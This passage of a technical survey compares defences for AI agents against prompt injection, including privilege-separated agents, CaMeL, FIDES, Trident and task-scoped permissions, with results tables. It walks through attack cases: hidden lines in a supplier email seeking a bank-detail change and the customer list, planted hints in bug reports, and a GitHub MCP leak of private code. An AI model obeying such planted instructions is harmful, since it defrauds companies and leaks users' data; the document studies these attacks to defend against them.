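Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, worked out how strict the form has to be. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and can pass only four kinds of value to the privileged agent that acts: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. No single value can express a new command, but a long enough series of numbers could encode one, so the researchers also cap the length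 of any list of values.

They built three agents this way and compared each with an undefended version.

| Agent | What the quarantined agent hands over | Attack success rate, undefended and defended | Task completion rate, undefended and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopper | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review: how favourable it is and how relevant | 31.7% and 0% | 21.8% and 22.4% |
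| Meeting scheduler | Suggested times, chosen from preset slots | 63.0% and 0% | 90.0% and 91.0% |
| Bug fixer | Type of bug, likely size of the fix, and the numbers of the files and lines to look at | 98.9% and 0% | 68.3% and 45.0% |

The shopper and the scheduler lost nothing, because the acting agent needs only a little information from a review or an email about a meeting. But in a bug report, people explain what went wrong in ordinary language, and much of that explanation doesn't fit into a category and a line number. The researchers also needed considerable testing to settle on the fields for the bug fixer's form.

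Most requests to a support desk are probably closer to the scheduler than to the bug fixer. A form with fields for the request type, order number and preferred delivery date would cover many of them. Complaints and unusual problems would fit the form badly, so they might go to a person who can read the original message.

Even a strict form can carry false information. An attacker who controls the quarantined agent can't make it pass on a command, but can make it report a high score for a bad product or point to the wrong file. The acting agent will then do its job properly using what it was told, and the harm depends on what that job allows it to do. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee.

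### When some free text gets through

Many designers will want a looser handoff, and two studies tested one. Cheng and Tsao split their email assistant in two. A reader agent saw the emails and wrote a summary, while an actor agent could send mail but saw only the summary. The summary had named fields, but some of them, such as the summary of the email's body, held free text. They then replayed the 649 emails that had beaten the single assistant:

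- With named fields but still only one agent, 14.18% of the attacks succeeded.
- With two agents but no fixed format, 0.31% succeeded, or two emails out of 649.
- With both, none succeeded.

Most of the protection came from separating the agents, since the reader had no tool for sending mail. The format helped less than the clean result might suggest, because injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. The actor received this content but didn't act on it.

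The second agent might act on an attack written to survive a summary and then persuade it. All 649 attacks came from a contest in which the target was a single assistant, so entrants had no reason to write attacks like that, and Cheng and Tsao tested none designed for that purpose. Their experiment shows that separation defeats existing attacks, but it gives much less evidence of how well separation works against attackers who know about it.

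*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) did test such attacks. Its system fixes bugs, the task on which the strict form had reduced performance the most. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and follows the progress of a Safe Agent, which edits the code but never sees the report. At each step the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters. The researchers had noticed that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, so they expected that a short hint could hold a useful clue but not an effective attack. A separate detector checks each hint and blocks suspicious ones.

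With the hints, the system fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for an undefended agent. With no communication between the two agents, it fixed none. The standard attacks, which had worked 97% of the time on the undefended agent, all failed. The fix rates aren't directly comparable with those of Jacob and colleagues, who used a different selection of bugs, but this result is clearly better because the system didn't reduce the number of successful fixes, whereas theirs reduced it by a third. Running costs roughly doubled.

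For the adaptive test, the researchers used a second model to refine short malicious hints over 100 rounds. They then planted an instruction in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent complied every time. This is very close to what the second position assumes, that an outsider completely controls the outward agent. The Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never worked, so chance seems to have played a part. But an attacker who can file bug reports can try again, and Hu and colleagues count any success as a security failure.

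The choice between these handoffs depends on how much a company trusts the internal agent to ignore harmful text. Fixed fields remove the need for that trust, although less work may get done. Short hints allow more work to get done but leave a small risk, which might be acceptable for a draft that someone will review and unacceptable for a payment.

### The supplier's message with two agents

In the supplier example, the outward agent reads the support inbox. It can consult the company's public pages, send a few standard replies and open a ticket. The ticket has fields for the type of request, the supplier's number and a reference to the original message. The internal agent handles tickets and can use the billing system.

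Suppose the outward agent again falls for every hidden instruction. It can't change bank details or search the customer database, because it has no tool for either. The ticket has no field for requesting the customer list, so the request never reaches the internal agent. The agent that the attacker controls therefore can't get the list, whereas on the read-only path it could, and the company had to stop the list from leaving.

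The false bank details are a harder problem, because the visible request fits the form. The outward agent can truthfully report that supplier 4417 has apparently asked for a change of account. If the company added a field for the new account number and let the internal agent enter it, the attacker would get paid without injecting anything into the internal agent.

Under David C's rule, a ticket from the support inbox shouldn't be able to start a change to the supplier's payment details. The company knows only that someone sent an email in the supplier's name, which doesn't give the sender the right to change where the company sends its money. The outward agent can send a standard reply asking the supplier to sign in to the company's supplier portal and enter the new details. For suppliers without a login, a finance clerk can open the message and call the number on file. This adds a step for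 genuine suppliers, but it stops a fraudster who hasn't also stolen the supplier's login or taken over its phone line.

The reference to the original message is the weak point. It lets the clerk check what the supplier wrote, but a developer might later let the internal agent follow it too, perhaps to save the clerk time. The agent would then read the hidden lines in a session with access to the billing system.

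## Third position: one agent, with outside data kept from steering it

A developer who lets the internal agent open a supplier's original message probably does so because the ticket left out something the agent needed. Much office work requires combining an outsider's text with internal records and an action. To settle a complaint about a late delivery, for example, an agent has to read the complaint, look up the order and perhaps issue a refund. Designers who separate data flows let a single agent do all of this, while software outside the model controls what each piece of data may influence. The complaint may supply an order number, but it may not determine which tools the agent calls or whose account receives the refund.

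*Trident* (2026) presents one of the newest designs of this kind. It opens with a job that would be hard to divide between two agents. A manager forwards a caterer's email about a team event, and the user asks the agent to do whatever the email requests, pay from the team's account and tell the manager when it's done. An agent without internal access couldn't pay, and one working only from a form could handle only the requests that somebody had foreseen.

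Tracking where data came from could also reduce the number of approvals users have to give. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user before running others. If the software tracks the origin of the data in each call, it can run the calls that comply with its rules and ask only about the rest.

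### Two older rules for secrecy and integrity

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules for keeping secrets on shared computers. Every program and file has a secrecy level. If $S(p)$ is the program's level and $S(f)$ is the file's, then:

- the program may read the file only if $S(p) \geq S(f)$, so it can't read up;
- the program may write to the file only if $S(p) \leq S(f)$, so it can't write down.

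The ban on writing down stops a program with access to secret files from copying their contents into a public one.

Ken Biba reversed the rules to protect data from corruption, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba proposed three policies, and the strict one is what people usually mean by the Biba model, according to Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*. It gives programs and files integrity levels, $I(p)$ and $I(f)$, which show how far others can rely on them:

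- the program may read the file only if $I(p) \leq I(f)$, so it can't read down;
- the program may write to the file only if $I(p) \geq I(f)$, so it can't write up.

A payroll program therefore can't take in figures from an unreliable file, and an unreliable program can't alter the payroll.

If an organisation used a single level for both secrecy and integrity, a program $p$ could read a file $f$ only if $S(p) \geq S(f)$ and $S(p) \leq S(f)$, which means their levels would have to be equal. The same would be true of writing. Each program could then use only files at its own level, and no data would pass between levels. The remedy, given in Ray's (2018) lecture notes on computer security, is to label secrecy and integrity independently.

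Independent secrecy and integrity labels don't help much if they apply to a whole agent, because a company's more secret data is often also more reliable. The customer database is both secret and reliable, while the support inbox is neither. An agent needs a high secrecy level to read the database, so it can't write to anyone outside, including the customer. If it also reads the inbox, it needs a low integrity level, so it can't correct a bill in the billing system either. A company can split such an agent in two, or keep one agent and label the individual values it handles.

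### Hiding the text or fixing the plan

Two simpler patterns came before the labelled designs. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model has the tools and sees only trusted input, mainly the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the work goes like this:

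1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which calls for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `VAR1`. It tells the privileged model the name `VAR1` but doesn't show it the text.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `VAR2`, and the user reads the summary.

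Instructions planted in the email may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools to carry them out, and the privileged model never receives them. Willison allowed the quarantined model's output to reach the privileged model only when it is a choice from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that it belongs to the set. He described his own solution as "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a developer who later lets untrusted text reach the privileged model by mistake undoes the protection.

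In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of calls before it reads any outside data, and the software refuses any call that isn't on the list. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to their boss. The model plans to read today's calendar and then email the boss at a stated address. It can read the calendar while it carries out the plan, so a planted entry can change what the email says, but can't add a call or change the recipient.

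Neither pattern labels data, which leaves a gap that *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) pointed out. For example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without seeing the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

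### How CaMeL checks each value

The DeepMind paper's solution was CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives a quarantined model the text and the type of answer it must return, such as an email address.

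The interpreter labels each value in the program and records which other values it came from. In CaMeL these labels are called "capabilities", which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a record of a value's sources and of who may read it. If a model extracts an address from an email and the program then renames it, the address is still labelled with the email as its source.

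Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written for that tool. The function receives the call's arguments with their labels, then allows or denies the call and returns a reason. In Willison's example, the policies always allow the agent to read the latest email, but allow it to send one only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

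No model takes part in this check, so an attacker can't get past it with persuasive text. The design also helps privacy, because the provider of the privileged model receives only the user's request. A smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own machine, so the email's contents need not leave that machine.

### The supplier's message with labels

In the supplier example, the company might give a CaMeL-style agent a standing instruction: if a message asks for a change of bank details, update the supplier's record and send a confirmation. The privileged model could write this program without seeing any message:

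```
message = read_next_message()
if ask_quarantined("New bank details?", message, yes_or_no):
    supplier = ask_quarantined("Supplier number?", message, integer)
    account = ask_quarantined("New account?", message, account_number)
    contact = find_billing_contact(supplier)
    update_bank_details(supplier, account)
    send_mail(contact, "We have updated your details.")
```

By the time the program reaches the billing call, its values have these labels:

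| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | An unverified outside sender | The sender and support staff |
| `supplier` | The same sender, through the quarantined model | The sender and support staff |
| `account` | The same sender, through the quarantined model | The sender and support staff |
| `contact` | The billing system, though the sender's supplier number selected the record | Finance and support staff |

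The company's policy for `update_bank_details` accepts an account number only if it came from the supplier portal or a finance clerk. Here `account` came from an unverified sender, so the interpreter blocks the call. Because the policy depends on the number's origin, this works whether the attacker hid an instruction or told a plausible lie.

The instruction to attach the customer list has no effect either. The quarantined model reads it and may try to comply, but it can only return an answer of the required type, and no line of the program opens the customer database. If another program did use customer data, the policy for `send_mail` could check the recipient against the label that lists who may read the data, and refuse to send it outside.

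But the interpreter would also block a genuine change of bank details, because the label records only that the number came from an outside message, not whether the supplier wrote that message.

### How FIDES lets the plan change

A CaMeL program can contain branches, such as the `if` line above, but the privileged model has to write them all in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planning model chooses each step after receiving the previous result. Its design, FIDES, comes from Microsoft and uses independent labels for integrity and confidentiality. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can be a list of the people who may read the data.

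Anything the agent derives from two pieces of data is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if finance and sales can read one file, and finance and support can read another, only finance can read a summary of the two.

The conversation that the planning model reads also has labels, which combine the labels of everything in it. One untrusted email would therefore make the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent would lose permission for most later actions. FIDES avoids this by checking each field of a tool's result before the planning model sees it. Fields that wouldn't make the conversation's labels more restrictive appear unchanged. FIDES stores the others as variables and shows the model only the variable names, so the model might see when an email arrived but not what it said.

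The planning model can pass a variable to a tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but then the conversation takes on the text's labels. FIDES checks tool calls against two kinds of rule:

- Under a trusted-action rule, the agent must have decided on the call in a trusted conversation, and the arguments that matter must be trusted.
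- Under a permitted-flow rule, everyone who will receive the data must already have permission to read it.

Kolluri and colleagues, who built on FIDES, apply the trusted-action rule to tools that change something. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. A user can therefore deliberately have the agent send a confidential file to a new customer, but an agent that has read a stranger's email can send data only to people who were already allowed to see it.

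In the supplier example, FIDES would refuse the billing call if the planning model had opened the message. If the message stayed sealed, the conversation would still count as trusted, and FIDES would block the call only if the designer's rule also required the account number itself to be trusted. Costa and colleagues give a similar example for a messaging tool, where the recipient must be trusted but the text may come from a web search.

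### When a rule blocks legitimate work

A clerk who has phoned the supplier and confirmed the new account needs a way to use it despite the rule. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways to relax such rules. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification releases restricted data under a policy.

Kolluri and colleagues added endorsement to FIDES in a design called Prudentia. They also told the planning model about the labels and rules so that it could avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. In their example, an email contains ten tasks, each of which requires a trusted conversation. If the agent opened the email without endorsement, the user would have to approve ten separate actions. With endorsement, the user vouches for the email once and the agent does the rest. Prudentia has no equivalent for declassification, because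 whether to release private data depends too much on the situation.

Endorsement is risky if it covers more than the person has checked. A clerk who endorsed the whole supplier message would also be vouching for its hidden lines, and Prudentia would then show them to the planning model as trusted text. The clerk should endorse only the account number, after the phone call.

Other work from 2026 tries to make refusals less disruptive. When a flow rule blocks a call, the software in *APPA* (2026) identifies the registered steps or authorisations that would make it acceptable, and any permission applies to that call alone. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call, so an agent may spend a long time analysing a security alert before its attempt to disconnect the affected computer is blocked for lack of approval. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before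 it runs. If some path leads to the disconnection without an approval, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which rewrites the program. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

### When the message has to choose the next step

Some requests leave part of the plan to outside text, and *Trident* sorts requests by how much they leave open. A request to tell Jane that the user will be 15 minutes late leaves nothing open. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a buffet fixes the sender and the subject, but not the actions. A request to follow whatever instructions are in Jane's email leaves everything open, and no policy can then always distinguish the actions the user wanted from those an attacker added.

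A program written in advance works poorly for the middle kind of task. *Trident* tested CaMeL on such tasks, and CaMeL's rules often refused calls that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the calls depended on outside text.

Structured extraction lets a small, checked part of the outside text affect the plan. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that should create a calendar event if one of three emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planning model uses that answer to decide whether to continue. If it continues, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the planning model reading it. FIDES can include an answer's type in the answer's label, so a rule may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but reject a sentence. As with the strict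 forms passed between two agents, an attacker can still cause a false answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to a folder of files, some of which are invoices. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, and the agent then emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker could use a malicious file to get that file sent to accounts, but could also do this by writing a real invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the system classifies the other files.

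A strict format doesn't always restrict an attacker this much. For example, an attacker's email address is valid, so it passes a format check. *Trident* therefore lets the planning model see only answers from a finite list, such as yes or no, a category or a supplier already on file. It keeps addresses, web links and free text sealed. OpenAI warns that fixed output formats and isolation greatly reduce the risk from outside text but don't remove it.

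*Trident* goes further by measuring, in bits, how much an outsider can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among $k$ categories counts as $\log_2 k$ bits. For the caterer's email, the planning model receives answers on whether there is an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. Together these count as $1 + \log_2 3 \approx 2.58$ bits. An administrator caps the total for such answers with an influence budget, $\beta$. A second budget, $\sigma$, covers what the planning model learns from whether a query or call succeeds. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can choose among at most $2^{\beta+\sigma}$ courses of action. The researchers proved this limit and checked the proof by computer.

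The limit gives stronger protection with small budgets than with realistic ones. In tests on tasks that depended on outside text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. A combined budget of 24 bits permits almost 17 million courses of action. Even one bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy allows. In the main tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything, and *Trident* attributes the results to the sealed text, the policies and the user's review.

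The policies work well for the caterer. A planted line in the email gives new bank details. The planning model receives only the supplier's identity from the email, and the software takes the account number from that supplier's existing record. A rule allows one payment of up to 5,000 dollars to that account. The software can't send the payment to the account number in the email, because that number is untrusted. The amount has to come from the email, since no internal record contains it, so an inflated bill below the limit could still be paid.

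### False answers and missed influences

A system can enforce every rule correctly and still give the user a false answer. If someone asks for a summary of three emails, one email may contain instructions to produce an empty summary, and the quarantined model may follow those instructions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their basic rule wouldn't prevent this. A stricter rule could require the text itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of outside emails at all. The labels don't protect a manager who bases a decision on the summary.

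Hiding text can also lead an agent to decide without information it needs. In one of Costa and colleagues' test tasks, the agent had to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were untrusted, so they were sealed. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The rules allowed the change because the agent had not opened the untrusted text.

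Agents that plan in advance have a similar weakness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which one agent couldn't get data for the exact machine or period requested and returned data for a similar one. The requesting agent carried on because it had written its program before it saw the reply.

Labels can also miss an influence that doesn't involve copying data. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if a supplier writes that the matter is urgent. If the supplier doesn't, `urgent` stays false and keeps its trusted label, even though the supplier's message determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies. Costa and colleagues chose not to track them all in FIDES. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may therefore learn a little about secret data, but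 preventing every such leak would block too much ordinary work.

Companies that combine labelled data with separate agents still have to protect the handoff between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL without added tool policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

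The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept the planted text away from their planning models. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added the email. A rule about the address's origin would probably not have helped, because the notification agent would have recorded the address as coming from its user.

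Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two channels. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction. Tool data travels separately as variables that keep their labels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains any of that data. In their tests, it stopped every attack of this kind. It covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each has one superior, but not agents that share memory or write to one another freely.

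### Who writes the rules

Someone has to decide which sources are trusted and what each tool may accept. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's admission that users must write and maintain security policies. He is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires this of ordinary users, because after two decades in application security he still finds Amazon's permission system hard to work out.

*SPA* (2026) identifies the same weakness in CaMeL's guarantees, which depend on every tool's policy being correct and complete. If the company in the supplier example wrote a careful policy for `update_bank_details` and later added a general `edit_supplier` tool without one, the attacker's account number could be entered through the new tool. A uniform rule, like those in FIDES, leaves fewer such gaps but can't express as many distinctions.

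The labels also have to be right. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the test collection used it. A company can't know which fields future attackers will use, so it has to consider who could have written to each one. For instance, a supplier's name in the billing system looks like internal data, but the supplier may have typed it into a web form.

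Christodorescu and colleagues add that these designs assume tools with clear meanings. A policy can restrict who receives an email sent with `send_mail` because the recipient is an argument of the call. When an agent operates a web page through clicks and keystrokes, there is no such argument to check, and rules about individual clicks would break easily.

*Trident* has a third model write some of the rules. At the start of a task, this model reads the user's request, the tool definitions and an administrator's general policy, then writes narrower rules for that task. It never sees outside data or the planning model's proposals, since either could carry an attacker's influence. If the agent needs a permission that the task's rules don't include, the software shows the user the exact call for approval, provided the administrator's policy allows it. That policy can still contain gaps. In one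 test, a planted instruction made an agent visit a web page because the hand-written policy allowed every task to do so.

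## Fourth position: permissions set for each task

Standing permissions tend to be too wide in the same way as the policy in that *Trident* test. A company chooses them to cover every job an agent might do, but the agent does only one at a time. Designers who set permissions for each task start the agent with very little access, grant more when a task needs it, and take it back afterwards.

### Why a standing role fits badly

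Suppose a manager asks the support agent which suppliers complained last week, and a colleague asks it to correct a supplier's misspelt address. If the agent's role covers both requests, it can edit supplier records while it reads complaints written by outsiders. If the role covers only the first, somebody else has to make the correction. Two agents with different roles would help, except with tasks that need the permissions of both.

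*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a case from software development. A coding assistant connects to GitHub using a classic personal access token with the `repo` scope. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 for writing, and they work in any repository the user can access. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools in that repository.

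If a token allows more than the task needs, an attacker can use the extra permissions. In the attack on GitHub's MCP server, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to publish private code. A fine-grained token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But if the user next asks the agent to fix a failing build, it needs write access, and the request after that may involve a different repository. The user could approve each additional permission, but people who want to get on with their work are likely to approve broad access.

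Ordinary software has the same problem. The paper cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, whose jobs change, but both suggest that organisations rarely trim permissions even for programs whose jobs stay the same.

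### From a request to a credential for one action

OpenAI describes a way to tie access to the request that made it necessary:

1. A member of staff asks the agent to do something, which creates a task.
2. The company's software represents the task as a token. It is bound to the person who asked and to the running copy of the agent, and it can state the permitted purpose and scope.
3. When the agent needs a system, its host software exchanges the task token for a narrower credential, which lasts a short time and is meant for one resource and one action.
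4. The system that receives the call checks the credential and applies its own rules.

The exchange in the third step lets the company refuse access earlier. If a clerk has asked for a summary of one supplier's message, the exchange can issue a credential for reading that message but not one for the customer database. The agent then has no credential to present to the database. The company can also keep the credentials outside the model's context window, so that planted text can't make the model reveal them.

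A token for paying one batch of approved invoices would have stopped OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing the subscription, which a spending limit in the payment system would not have done. The token would have had to list the invoices in a form the payment system could check. If it only described the purpose in a sentence, a person or program would still have to interpret that sentence.

Surapani and colleagues argue for authorising each tool call as it happens, instead of trusting a broad credential from the start. This follows complete mediation, the principle from classical security work that a system checks every access. For an agent, the check has to follow a chain of delegation. A user delegates to an agent, which may delegate to a second agent, which then calls a tool. Every program in the chain may hold a valid credential of its own, so the service has to establish whether the user's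 authority covers this particular action.

Even then, a series of acceptable calls can add up to something unacceptable. A credential for reading one customer's record does little harm by itself, but an agent that obtains 10,000 of them can copy the database. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named the two main gaps as enforcement while the agent is running and limits on such accumulation.

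Parts of this are already available. A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. An hour is a long time for software, though, and anything shorter needs either a service that can revoke tokens in use or a proxy between the agent and GitHub. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token already sent to another service may keep working after staff end the task, and work already under way may continue after they revoke a credential.

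### Temporary access above a minimal baseline

A new credential for every action may be more than a company's systems can support. In July, Microsoft recommended a simpler arrangement called just-in-time elevation. The agent keeps one identity, with a named owner, throughout its service, and its normal role has minimal permissions. When a job needs more, the agent receives a temporary role, a short-lived token, or approval for a single action. It returns to its normal role when the job ends.

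The support agent might normally search messages and draft replies. To correct the misspelt address, it would receive a role for editing that supplier's contact details and lose the role once it had saved the correction. Because the agent's identity doesn't change, its logs stay in one place and show which role it was using. Microsoft advises companies to build these roles around the smallest useful pieces of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams. The agent has to return to its normal permissions automatically, because temporary access without an expiry "becomes permanent access in practice".

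Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which works on the company's cloud platform, reflects the same compromise. According to Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials had the opposite effect. Microsoft responded by moving control from the model to the software that runs it.

Elevation shortens the time in which an attack can succeed, but it doesn't protect the agent during that time. If the agent has the supplier's message open while it can edit bank details, a few minutes are enough for an attack to succeed.

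### Removing write access in the middle of a task

An agent can begin a task with suitable permissions and then read something that makes them unsafe. On 19 October, Microsoft announced controls for such cases in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), a post by one of its vice presidents. A company can use them to remove an agent's write permission partway through a task while letting it continue to read.

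EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes three components. Dynamic Permissions ties the agent's access to its assignment and to the time the assignment needs. Dynamic Agent Risk continually assesses the agent's actions, using signals from the company's identity systems, data, devices, cloud services and networks. Dynamic Conditional Access responds to that assessment by narrowing the agent's access or asking for a person's approval. At the highest levels of risk, the company can isolate the agent or shut it down, and Bishop's *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (2026) also reports the shutdown option. Bradley's *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (2026) reports that Dynamic Permissions was in preview by 17 November, with rules for separating duties.

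The agent also can't receive access that its sponsoring employee lacks. This rule prevents a junior clerk from using the agent to reach the payroll, which would be the confused deputy problem again. The rule gives less protection when the sponsor is a finance director, because an attacker who misleads the director's agent can try to do anything the director is allowed to do.

If the support agent had temporary access to billing when it opened the supplier's message, the software could withdraw that access and let the agent finish a summary for the clerk. This resembles Meta's suggestion that an agent give up one property before it takes on another. But Meta's switch follows a fixed rule about what the agent has been exposed to, while Microsoft's depends on an assessment that may come too late or miss the attack. The agent also keeps its read access, so the customer list is safe only if the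 company closes the outbound channels at the same time.

### Charging the agent for what it holds

Elevation and withdrawal both need someone to decide how much access is too much, and for how long. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes using prices to make part of that decision. The idea dates back to at least 2004, when JASON, a group that advises the US government on science, suggested tokens for access to intelligence. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day.

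The agent version sets three limits on what the agent can do. The *baseline* is what it holds at rest, without paying. The *envelope*, which the owner sets in advance, is the most it can obtain without a change of policy. The *ceiling* is a list of combinations that the agent must never have, however much it pays. The list includes Meta's Rule of Two, which bars any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change or send things.

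Separate software, the issuer, leases the agent anything between the baseline and the envelope. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so the agent can hold read access for an hour and write access for 20 minutes. The cost per minute is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{1-\phi}\sum_g h_g\, w_g$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of each lease $g$, $h_g$ is a surcharge for repeated requests, and $\phi$ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already collected. With one of the Rule of Two's three properties, the multiplier is $1/(1-\tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.5$. With two it is 3. The third would make it infinite, and the issuer refuses such a request before it calculates a price.

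In the paper's example of the failing build, the agent can already read public issues, which are untrusted, so its multiplier starts at 1.5. Reading the code costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Writing to the public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together cost $3 \times (1+3) = 12$ units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write access, pushes the fix six minutes later and gives both leases back, having spent 93 units. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have spent 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

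The second example is an attack. The agent is summarising issues in a public repository, and one issue contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute.

| Minute | What the agent requests | What the issuer does |
|---|---|---|
| 92 to 99 | Read access to private repositories, one more each minute | Grants eight, while the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
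| 96 | Permission to open a public pull request | Refuses, because this would complete the forbidden combination |
| 100 | A ninth private repository | Finds the budget too low and asks the owner, adding the next 21 requests to the same question |
| Just after 110 | | Withdraws all eight leases, because the budget has run out |
| 125 | A public pull request again | Refuses, because the session has already held private data |

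The ceiling prevented the theft. The budget limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long. It also triggered a question to the owner, who could hardly miss the problem, because summarising some public issues doesn't require 22 private repositories. The refusal at minute 125 depends on a rule that a session keeps its properties after the permission ends, because the agent may still have the code in its context. The agent can't avoid this rule by starting a new session, because only a new task from the owner creates one, and any agents it delegates to inherit its properties and budget.

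These figures come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to make the design easy to follow, so they illustrate the design but don't test it. The limits are meant to hold whatever the model does, but only if every route the agent can use passes through the issuer and is labelled correctly. In the example, the agent held eight private repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes. If a web-search tool had an unlabelled outbound channel, the code could have left in seconds. The researchers therefore want any permission whose misuse can't be undone to go under the ceiling or require approval each time.

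The permanent properties also hinder some legitimate work. A developer who wants to move private code into a public repository needs a combination that the ceiling forbids, so either the owner has to approve an exception or trusted software has to clean the code and pass it to a separate session. An attacker can also deliberately use up the budget so that the agent can't work, although a budget that runs out during a simple summary is a useful warning sign.

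The owner can use the issuer's records from many tasks to correct the baseline. If the agent keeps leasing the same permission, the software proposes making it permanent. If a permanent permission goes unused, the software proposes removing it. The owner decides, because frequent use shows that the agent needs a permission but doesn't show that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

### Who decides what a task needs

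Every design in this position assumes that someone can say what a task requires. A clerk who writes "deal with the message from supplier 4417" may want the agent to summarise the message, answer it or carry out the request in it. Summarising it needs read access to one message, while carrying out the request could include changing a bank account. A person could decide which permissions each task needs, but this would take up much of the clerk's time.

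A model can draft the permissions from the request instead. The draft may be too narrow, so the agent stops or asks for more, or too broad, which leaves spare access for an attacker. An attacker can also manipulate the draft. If the clerk pastes the supplier's message into the request, the drafting model reads the hidden lines along with the clerk's words and may treat an extract from the customer database as part of the task. Marking the pasted part as a quotation wouldn't reliably prevent this, because models identify who is speaking largely by the style of the text, as Ye and colleagues found.

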